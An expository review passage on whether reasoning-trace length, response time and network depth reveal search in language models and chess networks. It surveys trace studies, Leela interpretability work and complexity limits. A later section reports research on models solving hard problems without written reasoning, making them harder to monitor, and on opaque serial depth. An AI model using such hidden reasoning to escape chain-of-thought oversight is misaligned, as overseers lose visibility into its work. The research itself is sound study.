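The match between human time and trace length in this experiment also depends heavily on averaging. For individual decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions within each of 28 combinations of offensive language. Averaging removes much of the noise in human response times, but the higher correlations apply to kinds of problem and are of little use for predicting how long any one decision will take.

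### From a long trace to search

A model that writes longer traces on harder problems may be writing out a search. As with a rat's pause, this inference holds only if nothing else makes traces longer on harder problems. In Davidson's experiment, closeness had a large effect without any change in depth, so closeness is one alternative explanation.

Longer sums take more writing but don't require comparing alternatives. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums that differed in one respect, such as whether they required a carry or contained a third number. The harder kind produced longer reasoning traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. They tested each contrast at three effort settings, but the setting barely changed the traces on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons amount to roughly 16 separate tests. The result is still good evidence that trace length follows the number of operations a sum requires,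 but it is not evidence of search.

Even the link with the number of operations is disputed. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family, wrote about as much on one-digit sums as on two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Their study used only 12 of the 168 arithmetic problems, which may explain why its result differs from that of Hu and Wang, who found a difference in the expected direction in almost every comparison.

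### Changing the effort setting

The GPT-OSS models have a reasoning-effort setting meant to control how much they write. Vankov and colleagues used it to test whether the length of a reasoning trace affects the answer. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the original tasks under five conditions, one of which removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. If a model answers a problem equally well without a trace, the length of its usual trace cannot measure work that had to be done in writing. The model may still have done the work within its forward passes.

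Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting, running GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across models and tasks but barely changed with effort. The correlation between task averages was 0.89 at every effort level.

The statistical test of whether effort makes a difference was inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did, which is below the usual threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence. The test used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

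A bigger problem is that the effort setting had little effect on trace length. On arithmetic, traces were about equally long at low and high effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang note in their methods that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting did not change trace length. They later interpret the small effect as a finding and suggest that the setting caps how much the model may write, while training determines how much it actually writes on each problem. This is plausible, but because trace length barely changed, the test cannot show that the match would survive a larger change.

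An effort setting that did work might also leave the match between token counts and response times unchanged. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of the two. Doubling the length of every trace adds log 2 to the logarithm of each token count, and adding a constant to one variable does not change a correlation. A stable correlation therefore indicates that effort does not change which problems get relatively long traces, but it does not show whether the extra tokens are useful.

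If training fixes how much a model writes on each kind of problem, the length comes from something like a stored policy, but the written reasoning could still be a search. Similarly, a chess player may habitually think for a minute in complicated positions and spend that minute comparing moves.

### Habits acquired in training

Vankov and colleagues attribute the match with human times to training data that pair harder problems with longer worked solutions. They argue that a model may write more on hard problems because it has learned to reproduce this pattern. Davidson replies that training also includes reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so could favour longer traces where they help. He also notes that his task has no correct answers to train on, although models may have picked up a general tendency to write at length about ambiguous comparisons.

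Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the idea by training language models from scratch on written records of A\* solving mazes. A\* is the search program that Taufeeque and colleagues had compared with the Sokoban network, and the number of operations it needs gives a precise measure of a maze's difficulty. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of a model's trace was only loosely related to the length of the true A\* record. The two lengths agreed mainly when a maze resembled the training examples, which suggests that the models were recalling roughly how long such records tend to be.

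These models produced text in the form of a search, but its length did not indicate how much search a maze required. They had learned by imitating records, however, and a model trained by reinforcement learning might behave differently. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) gives some reason to think so. It compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces, a process called distillation. The smaller models also produced long traces, but the average correlation between trace length and human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. Imitating long solutions therefore does not seem enough to match people as closely as DeepSeek-R1 does.

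DeepSeek-R1 still writes long reasoning traces when there is little to work out. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested it on sentences that people tend to misread and on ordinary control sentences. The traces were longer for the confusing sentences, as human processing times would suggest. But in one of the tests, traces for the ordinary sentences, which people read without noticeable effort, were most often around 1,000 tokens long, with another cluster around 3,000. Trace lengths can therefore differ between conditions as expected even when most of the length in both has some other cause.

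### Traces that end in wrong answers

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data released by de Varda and colleagues and found that models wrote more on the ARC puzzles that took people longer. But the models' traces were typically more than twice as long when the answer was wrong as when it was right, while people's failed attempts were about 8% shorter than their successful ones. The models' pattern is the opposite of what one might expect from a system that makes good use of extra time.

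Hard puzzles produce both long traces and failures, so Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The table shows how much longer or shorter the successful attempts were, separately for people and models.

| Task | People's successful attempts | Models' successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
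| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The contrast is clearest on the ARC puzzles. On intuitive reasoning, the difference for people was not statistically significant. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models, but the result for models reversed when Wang analysed the two groups together. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so neither result for models is reliable.

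Each model attempted each problem once, so the model figures compare different models on the same problem and do not show that a given model fails when it writes more than usual. The human data do not identify who made each attempt, so they cannot rule out that more careful people both take longer and succeed more often. That would produce the human pattern even if nobody gained from spending longer on a particular puzzle.

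Some people seem to have given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed ARC attempts, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. When Wang accounted for the number of changes, the time difference between successful and failed attempts fell by about half.

Long reasoning traces that end in failure are not evidence against search. A system that checks candidates in turn and stops at the first that works takes longer when none does. A model that searches without success should therefore write longer traces, unless it can detect that further search is pointless.

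The content of the failed traces suggests that candidates do not account for all of the extra length. On ARC puzzles, failed traces contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, they repeated more of their own wording. Repetition makes a trace longer without adding candidates.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, call this kind of unproductive loop a "thinking trap". They examined 6,023 responses from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. Wrong answers contained twice as many words like "wait" and "however" as correct ones. To test whether one such word leads to another, they inserted a "wait" into 100 responses that had none. The probability of a further "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. A trace can therefore be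 longer partly because one "wait" makes another more likely.

They then prevented the model from using these words. On a standard set of mathematics problems, responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy at any level of difficulty. Much of the length was therefore unnecessary for that model. The model may still have relied on revising its work, since it can abandon an approach without writing "wait" first. Larger models may also depend more on what they write.

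Other studies found similar patterns but controlled less for difficulty. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people believe and found that errors clustered among the very longest responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* found that OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on surgery exam questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. Harder questions could account for both results.

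### Counting branches

A reasoning trace has content that researchers can examine, unlike a pause. A trace would be evidence of search if it presented at least two possible steps or answers, worked out where each led, and kept or dropped each one on that basis. A trace that followed a single line of reasoning would not qualify, however long it was, and neither would one that checked the same answer repeatedly.

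Counting words like "wait" is a poor way to find branches. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts backtracking only when the trace revises or abandons an explanation already stated and then changes direction. Contrast words count only if they mark a correction. This rule still captures only part of search, since a trace can correct a mistake within a single line of reasoning.

*TsuGO* (2026) turns each reasoning trace into a tree. In each problem, the model has to find the move in the board game Go that decides whether a group of stones survives. Each move considered in the trace becomes a point in the tree, and each judgement that a line of play wins, loses or remains unclear becomes an end point. A switch from one possible first move to another counts as a jump, and a jump to a move already considered counts as backtracking.

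For example, a model might evaluate move A as lost and move B as unclear, return to A to try a different continuation, and finally return to B and evaluate it as won. The tree for this trace has two candidates and three jumps, two of which are backtracking. Another trace of the same length might follow A alone for twelve moves. Token count does not distinguish the two traces, although only the first compares alternatives.

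*ARBOR* (2026) counts such events in three kinds of puzzle, including the 24 Game, in which the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Traces on this puzzle sometimes derived the same result twice, typically with 12 branch switches and 7 rejected branches in between. These traces clearly branch, but they also duplicate work, so their length overstates how many different possibilities they cover.

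The models also reopened branches they had rejected. When the rejection had been correct, the reopened branch led to the final answer in only 0.5% of cases on the 24 Game and 1.1% on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about working out who has what from a list of clues. When the rejection had been a mistake, the figure on ZebraLogic was 33.4%. Reopening a branch makes the trace longer whether it corrects a mistake or wastes effort.

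Language models seem to generate more alternatives when problems are harder. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that generating hypotheses took up a larger share of a trace when mathematics problems were harder and traces were longer. If longer traces only contained more of everything, that share would have stayed the same. This finding supports the link between length and search more directly than a correlation with human times, although proposing a hypothesis is only the first part of a search.

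Branches in the text may also differ from the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of a model's reasoning barely reduced its performance. A researcher could test whether the written comparison of branches matters by changing a verdict partway through a trace, such as from "this move loses" to "this move wins", and letting the model continue. If the answer depends on the comparison, it should often change. In a similar test, Bush and colleagues altered the plan inside their Sokoban network, and the moves changed with it.

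The text can also leave out part of a search. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) used CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver combines numbers to reach a target. Models trained on shortened records of a search performed as well as models trained on the full records, apparently because they had learned to do part of the work without writing it. The length of the records also varied with the search method, even for the same problems. A method that kept only a few promising options at each level produced short records but missed correct solutions more often. A network that repeats some of its layers can apparently explore options without writing any reasoning, according to *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026).

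### More tokens allowed and more tokens used

Reasoning models tend to become more accurate when they can write more, and they tend to write more on harder problems. Neither finding implies the other, as two hypothetical systems show.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written on an easy problem | 1,000 | 300 |
| Tokens written on a hard problem | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy with traces cut to half their length | 60% | 80% |
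| Accuracy with full traces | 80% | 80% |

System A benefits from writing more but doesn't adjust the amount to the problem. System B writes five times as much on hard problems but gains nothing from the second half of its traces. System B would match human response times better, although only System A demonstrably uses the extra computation.

Real models can come close to System B on some tasks. GPT-OSS-120B wrote more on the problems that took people longer, yet Vankov and colleagues could shorten or remove its traces on five of six tasks with little effect on accuracy. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) also reports the longest traces on hard items, in a model that reasons about images, but finds no clear relation between length and accuracy on benchmarks that mainly test perception. A model that has misread an image may not be able to correct the error by writing more. The study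 classed an item as hard if both its own model and a comparison model got it wrong, so its result about difficulty is partly another example of long traces accompanying errors.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the task. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* distinguishes between choosing which evidence to collect and drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions but only modestly improved the choice of evidence. Choosing evidence is closer to planning, since it depends on predicting what each option would reveal.

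Longer traces can contain more errors even when the extra tokens improve accuracy. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on easy problems and gets 90% right, and writes 2,000 on hard problems and gets 40% right. If a researcher cut the traces on hard problems to 500 tokens, accuracy on those problems might drop to 20%. The researcher could not detect this benefit by comparing the model's long and short traces, because the model wrote them on different problems.

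Wang proposes randomly assigning different token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem, then measuring how often it succeeds at each limit. This resembles giving the Sokoban network a fixed number of thinking steps, and it would show whether the extra writing improves the answer. It would not show whether the model searches, because a model that adds long numbers column by column would also write more on longer sums and fail if a limit cut it off early, without considering alternatives. To distinguish that model from one that searches, researchers would also have to vary the number of plausible options in a problem while keeping the length of its solution the same.

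## Planning and reasoning within a fixed amount of computation

A model without a reasoning trace answers directly, and each forward pass runs the same number of layers however hard the question is. Many game-playing networks work the same way. On the same hardware, a 15-layer chess network takes as long to choose the capture of an undefended pawn as to find a forced checkmate. Because its depth is fixed, its response time doesn't vary with difficulty, whether or not it searches internally.

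Search could still take place inside the pass. Suppose a forking maze of depth 5 has food scattered along its corridors, and a network has a group of units for each of the 32 routes. The network could add up the food on all 32 routes at once and then pick the route with the largest total. This would compare complete plans by their predicted outcomes in only a few layers. Like the parallel wave, this method saves time but needs many more units as the maze gets deeper.

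### Strong chess without a search program

Most chess programs search explicitly, by generating many future positions and scoring them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without such search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a 16-layer network to predict these estimates from the position and the move. In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895.

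The system runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in an average position, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. Its thinking time therefore depends on the number of legal moves, not on how difficult the position is. Comparing moves this way is close to a search one move deep, but the system doesn't explore later positions outside the network, so any further look-ahead has to happen within a single pass.

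Stockfish did much of the searching before training, when it labeled the positions, a job that would have taken a single copy about 24 years. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, but only 1.33% of them began from a position in its training data, so it cannot simply look up the results. Its playing strength alone doesn't show whether it learned to look ahead or learned rules of thumb that carry over to new positions, such as the rule that a knight attacking the king and queen at once usually wins the queen.

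Explicit search still makes a large difference. In the same tournament, the neural chess program Leela Chess Zero had a rating of 2292 when its network chose moves directly and 2858 when it also ran 400 simulations per move. With that gap, the version with search would be expected to score about 96% against the version without it.

### Later moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network with the search program removed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and represents each square of the board separately, so they could examine its activity square by square. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of the network did not, because these seemed most likely to require look-ahead.

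In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its activity on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards, then copied its activity for one square at one layer from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. If the correct move became less likely, the original activity on that square must have contained information that Leela needed.

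In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the third move's destination square had an average effect equivalent to lowering the chance of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Among the other 61 squares tested, which excluded the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

Two further experiments suggest that Leela uses the later move by passing information from the third move's destination back to the first move's through attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting a single number in one head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the chance of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%.

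Other heads follow how particular pieces move. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of that piece's destination square. The effect was at least as large in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. Leela therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

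Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the third move's destination from the network's activity. It was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random connections. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the first. However, the evidence comes from difficult puzzles with one best line, and Leela may handle ordinary positions with simpler rules.

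A network that represents one line of moves has a plan, but search also requires comparing alternatives. Jenner and colleagues say they tested for look-ahead along one line and did not test whether Leela compares several.

### One line or several

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and to positions with two good options. Information about the seventh move, the player's fourth, was still detectable, though weak. The attention head that carried information back from the third move also seemed to carry it back from the fifth and seventh.

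To test whether Leela compares alternatives, Cruz found 609 puzzles in which it gave roughly equal chances to two first moves, A and B, that began different three-move lines. Disrupting Leela's activity on the square B moves to consistently made A more likely. This is weak evidence of a comparison, because the chances of all the moves add up to 100%, so anything that makes B less likely automatically makes A more likely.

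Disrupting the later squares was more informative. Disrupting activity on the destination of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and the same held with A and B swapped. This suggests that each line's continuation affects the score of its first move, and that the network's output then depends on how these scores compare. A system that worked this way would meet the definition of search, with the final comparison made across all the moves at once.

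The evidence for this comparison is weaker than the evidence for look-ahead. The effects varied between types of puzzle, and Cruz cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might recognise two familiar arrangements of pieces, each including the later square, without predicting what would happen in either line. Probes found some information about the opponent's replies, but disrupting a reply's square had no clear effect when it was different from the squares of the player's moves. This also weakens the evidence, because a search in chess should depend heavily on how the opponent can respond, although many of these puzzles may have had only one obvious reply.

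Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative moves in a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke the network's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to something a chess player would recognise, and found the 100 features with the most influence on each of the top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the distinct features in them. Switching off a feature also affected other features for the same move more than features for the competing move.

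Lin and colleagues interpret this separation as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. However, the network calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, which could account for some of the separation. When the two moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 14%. Separate features also don't have to represent separate futures, since the network could use two rules of thumb to assess two moves in parallel without looking ahead.

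In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 29% and preferred a pawn capture, at 36%. A search program that checked every legal move would find the checkmate immediately. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmating move's low probability partly to a white pawn near White's own king. When they removed this pawn, the probability rose to 92%. Whatever comparison Leela makes can therefore give too much weight to a feature of the position that is irrelevant to the right answer.

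### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Leela can also represent the winning line and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its activity after each layer to see which move it would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing. The resulting players grew stronger with depth, with ratings of 1055 after the tenth layer, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the last.

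On some puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them. The later moves were still present in the network's activity and still influenced the score of the correct move, though somewhat less than in puzzles that Leela solved.

About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the network's late layers favour safe moves. When they adjusted the activity there to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 72% of the puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously missed and to miss 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safe moves helps in some positions.

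A wrong answer to a deep problem is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot look ahead. In 97% of the puzzles that Leela dropped, it estimated a higher chance of winning when given the position after the correct move than when given the position after its own move. An extra pass for each of these two positions would usually have been enough to correct the mistake, although the first pass already contained the information for solving the puzzle.

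These experiments also suggest that the layer where a solution appears might substitute for latency. If deeper problems take more internal steps, their solutions might appear in later layers, even though every pass has the same length. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) offers some evidence against a simple version of this idea. It studies Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman switched off the network's attention heads one at a time and measured how much each affected a move's score. When the chosen rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for moves that attacked the king and queen together.

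The number of moves to checkmate did not predict the size of this shift. The shift exceeded that for the best other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for checkmate in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error. But Litman measured how the computation moved as the skill setting changed, not how deep in the network each puzzle's solution appears. A more direct test would keep the skill setting fixed and compare the layers at which the solutions to short and long puzzles appear. Litman also cites a 2025 study by Hu, Zhou and Zhang in which a language model did not rely on deeper layers for harder mathematics problems.

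### Hard problems without written reasoning

Language models can also solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this ability is growing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less.

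These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, so they do not show that Astra does 40 minutes of human-like search in a few passes. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model that recognises the right approach could skip them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that learn to predict text better during pretraining also reason better without written steps. Better prediction could give a model better stored knowledge, better internal algorithms or both.

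The study also found that some changes in network design help. One design that has attracted attention is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Every pass still takes the same time if the number of loops is fixed, but if that number varies with the problem, it becomes a new kind of latency, like the thinking steps in the Sokoban network.

Press reports before Astra's release said that it used loops. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in computational depth. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that loops explain Astra's shorter reasoning traces. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it may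 have less to write. A shorter trace alone therefore does not show that a model has moved its search into the forward pass.

Opaque serial depth measures how much step-by-step work a model could do without writing it down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, who define it as the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as written reasoning. If a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens, and each layer counts as one step, the whole response can contain a chain of 100,000 steps, but no more than about 100 can occur in a row without passing through a written token. This limit on hidden serial work does not equally limit how many alternatives the model can consider, because it can consider many in parallel.

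### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory makes this limit more precise. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. A shallow computation is not necessarily a simple one, since such circuits can multiply long numbers, sort lists, and add up the values of many listed routes to find the largest total.

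Some problems seem to require a chain of steps that grows with the size of the input, and written reasoning can supply one. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer whose number of written steps can grow polynomially with input length can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, the gain is much smaller.

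The content of the written steps matters too. If a model has to count from 1 to 100 before it answers, the extra tokens give it more room for parallel computation. But the numbers are the same for every problem, so they cannot carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next, and the response takes longer without any increase in serial depth. If accuracy improved, the cause could be the extra parallel computation or the change in instructions.

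These theorems concern problems of unlimited size, so they don't limit how well Leela can play on an ordinary board, where a large enough network could in principle store a move for every position. They do apply to chess generalized to boards of any size, with no limit on the length of a game. Perfect play then takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, which is more than a fixed number of layers or a trace of polynomial length can provide.

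### Following pointers

A much simpler problem shows why a process can require steps in sequence without being search. Eight numbered boxes each contain a slip of paper with the number of another box. The task is to start at box 1, follow eight slips and name the box at the end. If the slips in boxes 1 to 8 read 4, 7, 8, 2, 6, 7, 3 and 5, the path goes from box 1 to 4, 2, 7, 3, 8, 5, 6 and back to 7.

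The obvious method takes eight steps, because each slip must be read to find out which box to open next. A path of *n* slips takes *n* steps, so a person's response time would rise linearly with *n*, as would the length of a trace that listed each box. But there is at most one box to open next, so the method has no alternatives to generate or compare.

Theory suggests that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve pointer-following for lists of every length. Pointer-following is one of the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so if any of these problems is outside TC⁰, this one is. Most complexity theorists believe that some of them are, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal published their results. If so, longer lists eventually require more layers or written steps, even though the task involves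 no search.

However, the number of steps can grow more slowly than the number of slips. Repeated doubling works on all the boxes at once. In the first round, it follows the slip in each box to the next box, reads the slip there, and records where the two slips lead. In the second round, it follows these two-slip records in the same way to find where four slips lead, and the third round finds where eight lead.

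| Starting box | After 1 slip | After 2 slips | After 4 slips | After 8 slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Two slips lead from box 1 to box 2, and two more lead to box 3, so four slips lead from box 1 to box 3. Four more lead to box 7, the answer. The method takes three rounds instead of eight steps. When the number of slips is not a power of two, the method combines jumps, so 13 slips become jumps of 8, 4 and 1.

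In general, following a path of *n* slips takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so 1,000 slips take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. Each round requires more work, however. With eight boxes, doubling needs 24 lookups instead of 8, so it would be slower for a person opening boxes by hand but faster for a machine that can look inside all the boxes at once.

Attention heads can perform many lookups in parallel, so a transformer could in principle complete one round per layer. If it followed one slip per layer, 15 layers would take it 15 slips along the path. With doubling, 15 layers could take it as far as 32,768 slips, if it had learned the method and had enough capacity for the list. A more general version of the problem is to determine whether a path connects two points in a network. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve this version if their number of layers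 grows with the logarithm of the input length.

A system that uses doubling takes almost no longer on a path of 1,000 slips than on one of 500, so someone timing it might wrongly conclude that it had stored the answers. A problem's depth therefore depends on the method and hardware used to solve it. A researcher who plots latency against the number of slips is assuming that the system follows them one by one.
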